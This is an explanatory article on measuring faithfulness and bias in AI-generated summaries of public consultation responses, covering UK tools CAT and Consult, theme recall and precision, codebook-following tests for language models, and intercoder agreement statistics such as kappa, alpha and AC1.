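# Measuring bias and faithfulness in AI syntheses of many people's opinions

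## What an AI synthesis of opinions is and how it can go wrong

An AI synthesis of opinions is a short text or table in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can process and write prose) condenses what many people have written. The source is usually free text, such as answers to open questions in a public consultation, where a government invites comments on a proposal before it decides. People use models for this mainly because of the volume of text. France's 2019 national debate, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through an online platform. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries and uses the term "sense-making" for tools that cluster, label and summarise what citizens send in.

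An official who relies on a synthesis needs to know how faithful and how biased it is. Faithfulness is the degree to which the synthesis matches what the contributors said, with nothing invented, reversed or credited to the wrong people. Bias, or slant, is error that falls more on some groups or viewpoints than on others. Because bias depends on how errors are distributed, even a nearly perfect synthesis can be biased if its few mistakes all fall on one side, and a sloppy one can be unbiased.

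Syntheses come in three kinds. A list of themes with counts gives each recurring point a title and the number of responses that mention it. A prose summary presents the same material in paragraphs. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) is a prose summary of a month-long consultation by Canada's industry department, ISED. It reports that over 11,300 people left more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions, and that ISED used four language models to identify common themes. A consensus statement is a single text meant to win wide agreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to draft such statements from a group's opinions, and tried it out in a virtual assembly of 5,734 people in the UK.

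An evaluator can check different things in each of these kinds. Once people agree on what a theme means, a count of it is either right or wrong. Prose often has no counts, and words like "many" and "some" can fit a wide range of numbers. A consensus statement may contain a sentence that no contributor wrote, and it is meant to play down disagreement, so a missing objection may not be an error.

### From responses to a report

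Two British government tools, for example, turn consultation responses into a list of themes with counts. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), builds Consult. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Both tools first produce the list of themes, a step called theme generation, and then decide which of those themes each response mentions, a step called theme mapping. Officials review the list between the two steps and write the report at the end.

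The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains how CAT generates themes. CAT starts with a description of the consultation and the question, then runs a language model several times over the same responses, with each run standing in for a separate analyst. It shuffles the responses for each run, because their position in a long input can affect the result, and feeds them in batches. The runs produce many repetitive themes, which further model calls merge into one list with a title and description for each theme. CAT also extracts what the department calls "golden insights", which are points that only a few respondents make but that matter for policy.

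Consult works slightly differently, at least in the version described in DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025. A model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, and the software batches responses by that label before it looks for themes. Later steps merge duplicates and remove wording that implies a stance, so that the final list is neutral. DSIT's sample themes for a consultation on advertising unhealthy food include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". A count for a neutral theme such as "cost to drivers" would combine people who find the cost too high with people who find it fair, and a reader would need the separate agreement label to tell them apart.

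CAT's reviewers then read a random sample of responses alongside the machine's list of themes, and they can delete, reword, merge, split or add themes before approving the list. In the live pilots, this review took between one and five hours per 100 responses. Only the approved list goes on to theme mapping, where several models decide by majority vote whether a response mentions a theme. Formally checking the mapping is optional in CAT, because the department thinks staff time is better used on the list of themes and the final report. Consult's users can edit any of its outputs. With both tools, officials still have to interpret the results and write them up.

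Each step can introduce its own errors. If a theme is missing from the list and nobody notices at sign-off, the mapping step cannot count it, however well that step works. A mapping error changes a count. Even when the table is correct, whoever writes the report can describe it in loaded language.

Use of these tools is growing. CAT had processed 200,000 responses, more than eight million words, by the time of its 2025 evaluation. Consult has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, and the plan is to offer it to all central government departments from 2027, subject to further rollout and testing. Demand already exceeds capacity, and interested teams join a waitlist through the sign-up page, the UK government's *Consult* (2026). The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts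 the number of UK consultations at around 500 a year and the cost of analysing them at about £20 million.

Governments are interested in these tools because they save time and money. In one run, Consult sorted tens of thousands of responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Other governments have run similar experiments. The Australian government used AI to help summarise responses on the regulation of AI in high-risk settings, and *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, records that staff checked all outputs against the original submissions.

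### Four faults in one small example

Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that automated synthesis is never neutral, because each act of compression determines what an institution sees. That is also true of human summaries, and an evaluator needs a more specific idea of what to look for, which a small invented example can help provide.

Suppose a council proposes a flat daily charge for driving into the town centre and receives 100 responses. Sixty support the charge, mostly because they expect less traffic. Thirty oppose it, mostly because of the cost to people who drive to work. Ten want a different scheme, with a charge for each mile driven. A faithful summary is easy to write:

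> Sixty of the 100 respondents supported the charge, most often because they expected less traffic. Thirty opposed it, most often because of the cost to people who drive to work. Ten wanted a charge for each mile driven instead.

A busy official might check such a summary by comparing its numbers with a spreadsheet, or by looking whether both sides appear in it, or by looking up one or two of its claims. Each of the four summaries below would survive at least one of those checks. The first has an omission, meaning that it leaves out an opinion in the source:

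> Sixty respondents supported the charge, most often because they expected less traffic. Thirty opposed it, most often because of the cost to people who drive to work.

The synthesis leaves out the ten people who wanted a charge per mile, even though both of its sentences are true, both numbers are correct and both sides appear. A reader who adds up the numbers gets 90 and will probably assume that the other ten left the box blank.

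A misstatement is an opinion that the synthesis invents, alters or credits to the wrong people:

> Sixty respondents supported the charge, thirty opposed it, and ten wanted it to apply only at rush hour.

Now the numbers add up to 100, and the last clause sounds like something people write to councils, but nobody wrote it. To find that out, the official has to open the ten responses, and nothing in the spreadsheet gives them a reason to. Attributing a real opinion to the wrong people is the same fault. For example, a summary might attribute the worry about people who drive to work to the supporters, and a search of the responses would still find that worry.

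Distorted prevalence is a wrong impression of how many people hold a view:

> Many respondents supported the charge because they expected less traffic, while many others opposed it because of the cost to people who drive to work. Some wanted a charge for each mile driven.

The synthesis includes every view with its proper reason, and it has no false numbers because it gives none. But most readers would think opinion was split almost evenly, when supporters outnumbered opponents two to one.

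Slanted wording presents one side's view more favourably although each stated fact is correct:

> Sixty respondents supported the charge, most often because they recognised that it would cut traffic. Thirty complained about the cost to people who drive to work, and ten held out for a charge for each mile driven.

The counts and reasons are correct, but the verbs favour the supporters. People can only "recognise" what is true, so the first sentence implies that the supporters' forecast is correct, while "complained" makes an argument sound like an expression of annoyance. With "hoped" in the first sentence and "pointed out" in the second, the same facts would favour the other side. Comparing numbers cannot detect this kind of bias.

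### Random error and bias

Any of these faults can occur at random or mostly on one side. Suppose the mapping step fails to record the positions of ten of the 100 respondents. If the failures are spread evenly, the table loses six supporters, three opponents and one person who wanted a charge per mile. It then shows 54, 27 and 9, and the shares are still 60%, 30% and 10%. If all ten are opponents, the table shows 60, 20 and 10, so support rises to 67% of the recorded positions and opposition falls to 22%.

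The tool handled 90 of the 100 responses correctly in both cases, so an accuracy figure alone cannot reveal a bias. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* says ISED reported a success rate of at least 90% for its pipeline in sorting the Canadian responses into categories. A 90% rate is compatible with either table, and ISED did not make clear how it judged success.

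Random error can do harm too. Suppose the tool loses nobody but puts 10% of each side in the opposite camp. It counts six of the 60 supporters as opponents and three of the 30 opponents as supporters, so it reports 57 supporters and 33 opponents. The error rate is the same for both sides, so this is not bias in the sense of error that falls more on one group. But the larger camp loses more people, and its lead shrinks from 30 to 24.

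Language is one likely reason for errors to cluster. The Department for Transport notes that a model may do worse on poor English or slang, which can correlate with age or background, though the department's own tests of CAT found no systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A model could similarly do worse on some viewpoints even where it is equally accurate across demographic groups, and the Canadian consultation offers some evidence of this.

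Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* compared the official summaries on two of the consultation's topics with 5,253 records from 2,861 participants. It measured semantic coverage, which is roughly how well a summary's sentences match a submission in meaning. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length did, although the statistical significance depended on the embedding model (the software that turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings). Low coverage was concentrated in certain areas of opinion, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight.

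Low coverage suggests that a summary omitted a person's point but doesn't prove it, since the summary can make the same point in very different words. Still, if a summary of views on AI strategy has lower coverage of people who distrust technology, an average score would hide that pattern.

### Respondents and the public

A faithful synthesis can still be a poor guide to public opinion. People choose whether to answer a consultation, and those with strong feelings or a stake in the outcome have more reason to do so. Suppose 60 of the 100 respondents supported the road charge, but a proper random survey found that only 40% of the town did. Reporting the 60 would still be faithful to the responses, and a tool that changed it to 40 would be unfaithful even though 40% is the better estimate of what the town thinks. The council could address an unrepresentative set of respondents by changing how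 it recruits them or by running a separate survey.

For this reason, the Department for Transport prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages in its internal guidance. This is sensible protection against reading too much into a number, but vague quantities are also the reason the distorted-prevalence summary was so hard to fault.

CAT gives its users percentages, each with a 95% confidence interval. The software draws 1,000 random resamples from the analysed responses (the same response can come up more than once), recounts the theme in each one, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For 60 supporters out of 100, the range would be about 50% to 70%. This shows how much the percentage might change with a different but comparable set of respondents. It doesn't account for people who would never answer a consultation, or for the model's misreadings.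 If CAT missed ten opponents, the interval would be based on the wrong percentage.

Some responses may not come from people. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the UK health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping as fraudulent, and that excluding them reversed the apparent balance of opinion on restricting disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that these bots only ticked boxes. But software can now write free text just as easily, so a synthesis could be completely faithful to responses that a bot campaign submitted.

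### Three candidates for ground truth

To find any of the four faults, an evaluator needs a ground truth, the standard against which to score the synthesis. The road-charge example has one because its 60, 30 and 10 were invented, but in a real consultation somebody has to establish what the responses contain. The evaluator can use a panel of human coders to check whether people who read the same responses, ideally without seeing the machine's answer, arrive at the same themes and labels. An automated judge is a language model that scores the synthesis in place of a person, usually against written criteria. Endorsement means asking the participants how well the synthesis represents their views.

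## Building and checking the list of themes

Social scientists sorted free text into categories long before language models existed. They record the categories in a codebook, a list of themes with definitions and rules for deciding which themes a response contains. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard textbooks by Krippendorff and Neuendorf and describes a codebook as the measurement rules that every coder must follow, including a model used as a coder. The list of themes that CAT or Consult produces serves the same purpose, so an evaluator can hold it to the same standards.

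### How analysts write a codebook

Analysts first choose the unit, the piece of text that gets a label, such as a sentence, a whole response or a news article. Suppose someone tells the council that the road charge would clear traffic from the high street but that her carer could not afford it. If each response can be given only one theme, a coder has to discard one of her points. CAT and Consult label whole responses and allow several themes for each, which keeps both points but doesn't record which mattered more to her.

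The analysts then draft categories from a sample by attaching short descriptive codes to passages and grouping the codes into broader themes, usually after some discussion. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses. For one question in its call for ideas on an integrated transport strategy, the department's researchers wrote a codebook from 50 responses, tested it separately on the next 50, and discussed and added any new codes they found.

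Each theme also needs a definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, propose a format that people and models can both read. It has a label, a one-sentence definition, a note on what else belongs, a note on what does not, and an example on each side of the line. In their version of a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, students who fight the police do not count as a riot and go under "violent political demonstration" instead. An entry for the road charge might look like this:

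> Label: Cost to people who drive to work.
>
> Definition: The respondent says that car commuters would find the charge hard to afford.
>
> Include: people who speak for a relative, a colleague or their staff.
>
> Exclude: the council's cost of running the scheme; statements that commuters can easily pay.
>
> Example: "I start at six, there is no bus, and this takes £60 a month out of my wages."
>
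> Counterexample: "Anyone who can run a car can find three pounds a day."

Without the second exclusion, the count would combine people who object to the cost with people who dismiss the objection.

Analysts stop revising the list when further responses bring no new themes, a point they call saturation. They have to judge when they have reached it, and a short run without new themes is weak evidence that they have. If 5% of respondents mention a theme, the chance that it is absent from 20 responses in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 59 responses to bring that chance below 5%.

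A finished codebook can omit much of what its authors know. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook on how governments claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. Coders who had gone through several rounds of training reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, but independent coders who applied the published codebook reached only about 0.43. A language model is in a similar position to the independent coders because it has not taken part in the training discussions either.

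For this reason, when the model disagrees with human labels, Tai and Li read five to ten of the disputed texts and ask which label the written rule supports. They treat the disagreement as the model's error if the rule clearly supports the human label, and suspect the human label if the rule clearly supports the model's. If the rule is vague or contradicts another rule, they rewrite it and test the new wording on texts they had set aside. In the credit-claiming codebook, one rule put statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do in a purely descriptive category, while another allowed statements about the future to count as claiming credit. Consultation responses are full of "should", so a consultation codebook could easily contain the same conflict.

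The rewritten rule brought Meta's Llama model somewhat closer to the human labels. A further rewrite, which Tai and Li designed around the errors of Google's Gemma model, improved Gemma's results but worsened Llama's, so it makes sense to test a codebook with the model that will use it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that models coded better with codebooks that models had revised with targeted expert input than with one that experts had revised for months. A model-revised codebook may be harder for people to read, which would be a drawback in a consultation, where officials have to approve the list.

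### Themes lost before the counting starts

In *MIMDE* (2024), Francis and colleagues, some of whom later worked on CAT, measured how well theme mapping works when the list of themes may be incomplete. They had language models generate themes and map them to responses, then compared the result with a human mapping to human-written themes. The best model scored 0.45 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra labels. CAT later scored 0.75 in a mapping test that supplied the human list of themes. Newer models probably account for some of the difference, but a tool that misses a theme also can't apply it to any of the responses that mention it.

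When a theme is missing from the list, a person who gave a reason can also be recorded as giving none. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers could mark a response "Other" if it raised a point outside the list, or "No Reason Given" if it gave no clear reason for its view. When reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given" in 32% of cases. In those cases, Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason, but the reviewer thought the person had given one that the list did not cover.

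Sometimes the tool finds a theme and a later step removes it. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents through an automated pipeline. It produced 57 overlapping themes, and two more passes reduced them to nine. The researchers had set the criteria for merging, and Leam argues that whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist. In Scotland, four officials had edited Consult's list before the mapping began. The reviewers later felt that the tool's original long list had covered most of the points they had marked "Other", and they wished they had changed the themes less. An evaluator who keeps the list from every stage can tell whether the model missed a theme, or the merging step or the officials removed it.

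### Scoring a machine's list against a human one

To score a machine's list, the evaluator needs a second list that people wrote from the same responses without seeing the first. The evaluator then compares every machine theme with every human theme and decides whether the two make the same point. With 12 machine themes and 10 human ones, that means 120 comparisons. Two proportions summarise the result:

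$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{human themes with a match}}{\text{all human themes}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{machine themes with a match}}{\text{all machine themes}}$$

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. Suppose 8 of the 10 human themes have a match, and 6 of the 12 machine themes do. Recall is 0.80, precision is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.62. Six machine themes can match eight human ones because a broad theme like "cost" may match both "cost to commuters" and "cost to small shops", so a machine can raise its recall by using broad themes.

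The Department for Transport ran this test on CAT with 11 questions and about 9,100 responses, for which people had written 165 themes. An automated judge that the department had checked against human decisions did the matching, and the department averaged the results over five runs because the output varies from run to run. Recall was 0.75, which the department equates to 124 of the 165 themes. Precision was 0.50. The results differed a good deal between questions:

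| Questions | Authors of the human list | Human themes per question (average) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the transport strategy call for ideas | Department researchers | 11 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Five from a first survey of crowd workers | Alan Turing Institute researchers and crowd workers | 12 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.32–0.46 |
| Three from a second survey of crowd workers | Alan Turing Institute researchers and crowd workers | 22 | 0.57–0.84 | 0.50–0.67 |

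The length of the human list probably explains some of this. Both crowd-worker surveys followed the same procedure, but the human lists were nearly twice as long in the second. Average recall fell from 0.80 in the first survey to 0.68 in the second, while average precision rose from 0.40 to 0.57. If each match paired one human theme with one CAT theme, CAT would have produced about 25 themes per question in both surveys. Its precision would then look worse in the first survey mainly because people had divided the responses into fewer themes.

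The department says precision may be low because the human analysts missed themes that are in the responses, because they saw those themes but thought them too minor to list, or because CAT made themes up. Only the last would be a misstatement, and the test cannot distinguish the three because the judge only decided whether themes matched. Differences in level of detail could also lower the score. When the department tried CAT on older consultations, some of the human lists had themes as general as "Benefits (general)", where CAT listed specific benefits.

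Some evidence supports the kinder explanations. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators compared human and machine codes for interview passages without knowing which was which, and chose the machine's 61% of the time. They described the machine's codes as concise, specific and well-formulated. But they may have chosen some of them for their phrasing, and a theme that nobody raised can be well phrased. A more direct test is to read the responses that the tool assigns to each unmatched theme. If none of them supports the theme, the tool invented it, and if many do, the human analysts missed it.

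The 25% of human themes that CAT missed are a bigger concern for anyone worried about omission. Such themes might be ones that people only imply. In Turobov and Coyle's study, five human experts noticed relationships and assumptions that the documents left implicit, and the models missed important context. If one side of a debate tends to argue by implication or irony, a tool with this weakness would omit more of that side's themes, and overall recall would not reveal the imbalance. The evaluator would have to calculate recall separately for themes raised mostly by supporters and those raised mostly by opponents.

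CAT's recall was 0.90 in its live pilots, which covered 32 questions and 480 final themes, but the department measured this by comparing CAT's list with the version that reviewers had edited. Themes they left alone counted as successes, themes they removed or substantially reworded counted against precision, and themes they added counted against recall. The rewording rule was strict, and even a new title above an unchanged description counted as an error. However, the reviewers had seen CAT's list, and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to an answer you have been shown) could have led them to accept its themes and overlook its gaps.

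The transport strategy call for ideas appears in both tests and is the closest available comparison between them. Recall averaged 0.75 on its three blind questions and was 0.84 across its 19 live ones, although the blind test used 200 responses per question and the live questions averaged about 2,300. Recall in the live pilots ranged from 0.77 for a survey of Kharkiv residents to 1.00 for two other exercises. One of those two, on net zero ports, averaged only 34 responses per question, and the team read them all, so its result is stronger evidence than a perfect score from reviewers who read a sample.

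Researchers have also matched themes by hand. The department describes a test in which Player and colleagues (2025) compared themes from DECOTA, a tool for analysing free text, with human themes on four survey datasets. Two researchers sorted the comparisons into agreement, complementary meaning, disagreement and silence (the theme was absent). DECOTA captured between 80% and 100% of the human themes, depending on the question, and 10% were absent overall. The 80–100% range includes complementary themes, which share an underlying meaning without making quite the same point, so the standard was looser than the one CAT's judge used.

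*MIMDE* tested 20 models from 2024 or earlier and found recall between 0.46 and 0.80 on human-written responses. Scores were 0.1 to 0.2 higher on responses written by a language model, probably because those express the same points more uniformly. A developer who tests a tool only on artificial responses would therefore overestimate how well it works. *MIMDE* also measured redundancy, because some models listed several versions of the same theme. Readers who take each version for a separate concern may think the point is more widespread than it is.

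### The leftover category

Writing a second list takes a lot of work. An easier test is to let reviewers mark any response that makes a point missing from the list, then count the marked responses. In the Scottish evaluation, reviewers added "Other" to 14% of responses. They used the label 793 times in total, while Consult used it 47 times.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found a much lower rate. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of 70,738 responses to a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. Consult itself did not have this option. The Incubator concludes that the list was complete enough and omitted no common theme.

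The two percentages are not quite comparable, because some Scottish reviewers used "Other" to record a negative attitude, and some used it by mistake when a suitable theme was already on the list. The sign-off process had also changed. The Scottish evaluation suggested keeping more of the long list, and the DWP officials chose their themes from a long list, so a real improvement is plausible too.

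Even a rate of 4.5%, or about 3,200 responses over 17 questions, could hide a missing theme. No theme is missing if those responses all raise different points. But if several hundred of them make the same point about one question, that point is about as common as the main themes, which the Department for Transport assumes each appear in at least 5% of responses. Somebody has to read the leftover responses to find out.

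Comparing the rate between groups also gives a rough test for bias. It was 4.41% for people who reported a health condition or disability, 4.39% for people who reported none, and 5.80% for people who preferred not to say. The Incubator calls these differences practically insignificant because Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two characteristics go together, was 0.02. That is fair for the first two groups, but the rate was about a third higher for people who preferred not to say, and Cramér's V tends to be small when both the group and the outcome are uncommon. People who don't want to tell a benefits department about their health might well give distinctive responses.

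A list can also be incomplete because it was made before all the responses arrived. DWP officials began generating themes before the consultation closed, so late responses could have raised new points. After it closed, the Incubator had a reviewer check Consult's mapping of 200 responses per question, and the reviewer and Consult agreed slightly more than before. This is reassuring about the mapping, but the leftover rate among responses that arrived after the list was made would have tested the list more directly.

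A low leftover rate can also come from themes so broad that they hide disagreement. Suppose the council's list has the themes "traffic", "cost" and "how the charge should work". The ten people who want a charge for each mile driven fit under the last theme, along with supporters who want the flat charge to end at six o'clock. Every response fits a theme, so the leftover rate is zero, but readers of the table can't tell that ten people want a different scheme. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that a model produced fewer and substantially larger themes than a human analyst did. The Scottish reviewers had to split one such theme, "all protected characteristics", into a theme for each characteristic.

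To catch such themes, a reviewer can separate the responses in each of the largest themes by whether the person supported the proposal, and read a few from each side. If the two sides are asking for opposite things, the theme needs splitting. CAT has an option to generate separate lists of themes for people who agreed and people who disagreed.

It is safer to have people do the leftover test than to leave it to the model. Consult's 47 uses of "Other" suggest this, and Tai and Li found something similar with the Pakistani codebook. Llama correctly labelled only 42% of the reports that belonged in the leftover category and labelled 30% of them as assassinations. This was partly because the original definition was little more than a statement that the category was for events that fit nowhere else. Tai and Li rewrote the definition to specify when the category applies, and tightened the entry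 for assassinations. The model's F1 for the leftover category then rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on new texts, which is still poor.

### Searching for rare themes

A point that a dozen people make is likely to disappear when a tool merges thousands of draft themes into a short list, so CAT searches for its golden insights separately. In the live pilots, reviewers finished with 749 golden insights and 480 main themes, and CAT's recall for the insights was again 0.90. The department has no blind result for this search, because the human lists in its blind test did not separate rare themes from common ones.

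The live figure is weak evidence about whether CAT missed rare themes, because reviewers read only a sample of responses, and a rare theme may not appear in it. If a share *p* of respondents mention a theme, the chance that it is absent from a random sample of *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The department built a calculator to work out how many responses reviewers should read. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each mentioned by at least 5% of respondents, the recommended number is 120. A sample of that size has about a 0.2% chance of missing a given theme that 5% of respondents mention, a 30% chance if 1% mention it, and an 89% chance if 0.1% do.

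CAT had perfect recall on golden insights in a consultation about booking driving tests, for example. Each question drew about 25,600 responses on average, so 0.1% of respondents would be about 26 people. A reviewer who reads 120 responses can judge the golden insights on CAT's list but will usually not see one that CAT missed. An evaluator could estimate recall better by adding a few unusual responses to a test set and checking whether their points appear on the list.

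### Whether the model follows the definitions

A good list of themes helps little if the model doesn't apply the definitions. Suppose the council defines a theme called "Fairness" as the complaint that the charge hits people on low incomes hardest. Supporters also use the word, to say that it is only fair for drivers to pay for the roads. A model that goes by the label would count both arguments under the theme, and the table would wrongly show supporters making an argument that belongs to opponents.

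Halterman and Keith designed tests for this. One changes the order of the themes, which should not affect the model's answers. In another, they add a rule that a theme does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, and add a sentence about elephants to some of the texts. The model should reject the theme only when both the rule and the sentence are present. They also replace the themes' labels with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or swap them so that each label has another theme's definition.

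The small models tested in 2024 were sensitive to the order, did poorly on the elephant rule, and lost accuracy with neutral or swapped labels. One model labelled a sentence about school funding as support for welfare, even though the codebook excludes education from that category. In one comparison, the same model did better with labels alone than with labels and definitions.

More recent research finds that definitions do help. In a study by He and colleagues, four models classified political events in news reports. Their average F1 rose from 0.46 with labels alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries changed 21% of the answers. The order of themes could therefore change a consultation's results, and an evaluator can test for this without human labels.

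Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions and recorded which one each answer matched. If "riot" now has the definition of an assassination, a model that follows the codebook should label reports of assassinations "riot". A model that relies on what it already associates with the words will keep calling them assassinations. The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind:

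| Texts | Model | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | Mistral-7B | 11 | 56 | 33 |
| US protest reports | Llama-3.3-70B | 25 | 57 | 19 |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | Mistral-7B | 13 | 21 | 66 |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | Llama-3.3-70B | 25 | 45 | 31 |
| Party manifestos | Mistral-7B | 3 | 30 | 67 |
| Party manifestos | Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 50 | 51 |

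The Mistral figures are averages over ten ways of swapping the definitions, with 1,000 texts each. The Llama figures come from one swap and 200 texts, so they are less certain. Mishra and colleagues also trained two small models further on human-labelled texts, which made them more accurate under the normal codebook. Under the swapped codebook, this training made the models more likely to keep the original label in every case, and reliably better at following the new definition in only one case out of six. Good accuracy on old consultations might therefore mean that a model has learned the old labels, which is a risk if officials later change a definition. Both models followed the new definitions much more often when Mishra and colleagues also relabelled the examples in the prompt to fit them.

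A swapped codebook is a strange instruction, and a human coder might also hesitate to call an assassination a riot. Failing the test shows that the label strongly influences the model's answers, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores definitions altogether. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models the wrong definitions for a task, detecting toxic comments online. The models' answers changed but their stated confidence didn't, so an official can't rely on that confidence to find out whether a model is using the right definition. Correct definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvements fixed only 35% of the errors that the models had made when given just the name of the task.

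Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may follow a codebook more closely. The tests take little enough work that a department can run them on whichever model it uses. For the road charge, the evaluator could rename "Fairness" to "Theme 4", keep the definition, and map the responses again. If the number of responses assigned to the theme falls mainly among supporters, the original label had led the model to credit them with an argument they did not make.

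## Measuring agreement between coders

After officials approve a list of themes, an evaluator can test the mapping step by asking people to label some of the same responses. Careful readers sometimes choose different labels, so the evaluator also needs to know how much people differ from each other. Intercoder reliability is the degree to which coders working separately give the same labels to the same texts. The statistics used to measure it can also compare a machine with a person, but different statistics can give very different results for the same labels, especially when few people mention a theme.

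### Four statistics for one rare theme

Suppose the council's list for the road charge includes the theme "exempt unpaid carers". Two coders read all 100 responses and decide whether each one mentions it:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 4 | 3 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 90 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses to which both coders give the same answer, which here is (4 + 90) ÷ 100 = 0.94. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If each coder had said yes to seven responses picked at random, without reading any, they would still have agreed on about 87 of the 100, nearly always because both said no.

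Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 correct for this with the same basic formula. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, from the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, and divides by the largest value that the difference could have:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, explains that the three statistics differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

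In kappa, *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder labeled responses at random, at their own rate of saying yes. If those rates are *a* and *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Each coder said yes to 7% of the responses, so *p*ₑ is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, and kappa is 0.07 ÷ 0.13 = 0.54.

Alpha uses a single rate, *q*, the average of the two coders' rates, so *p*ₑ = *q*² + (1 − *q*)². It also adjusts for small samples by replacing *p*ₒ with (1 − 1/(2*n*))*p*ₒ + 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of responses. With 100 responses, this raises the observed agreement only from 0.94 to 0.9403, and alpha is also 0.54. Alpha's main advantage is that it can handle more than two coders and responses that some of them skipped.

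AC1 is based on the assumption that coders guess only on hard cases. With two possible answers, a guess has a one in two chance of producing agreement. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when the labels divide evenly between yes and no. Half of that is *p*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*). In the example, *p*ₑ is only 0.13, so AC1 is 0.81 ÷ 0.87 = 0.93.

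### Why the results diverge

The same number of disagreements can lead to quite different results depending on how common the theme is:

| Both yes | First coder only | Second coder only | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3 | 3 | 47 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 90 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 86 | 0.86 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.84 |

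When half the responses mention the theme, kappa, alpha and AC1 are equal. When only 7% do, coders who almost always say no will almost always agree, so kappa and alpha count most of the agreement as chance. AC1 counts little of it as chance because its formula assumes that coders rarely had to guess if their labels are lopsided.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2*q*(1 − *q*) is the probability that two independent coders who both find the theme at rate *q* would disagree. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. As a result, AC1 is 0.84 in the last row of the table, even though the coders never find the theme in the same response.

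Kappa's critics also have a point, because kappa can be low even when coders agree on nearly everything. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), a health study with eight raters, one item had 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027. On five other items, all the raters gave the same answer every time, and the researchers could not calculate kappa because *p*ₑ was 1, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

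In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term would be right only if coders labelled everything independently of what they read. The Department for Transport similarly considers random guessing unrealistic among professionals. In *Interrater reliability*, McHugh (2012) also doubts kappa's assumptions and recommends reporting both kappa and raw agreement. She thinks researchers can safely rely on raw agreement if the coders are well trained and unlikely to guess.

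That last piece of advice doesn't suit rare themes. A coder who skims past a sentence about carers and records a no has not guessed, but the theme is still missing from the count. Of the ten responses in which at least one coder found the carers theme, the coders agreed on four. Kappa's 0.54 reflects this better than AC1's 0.93, even if one disputes how kappa accounts for chance. An evaluator worried about omission can also print the four counts, which take up little room and let readers see where the agreement came from.

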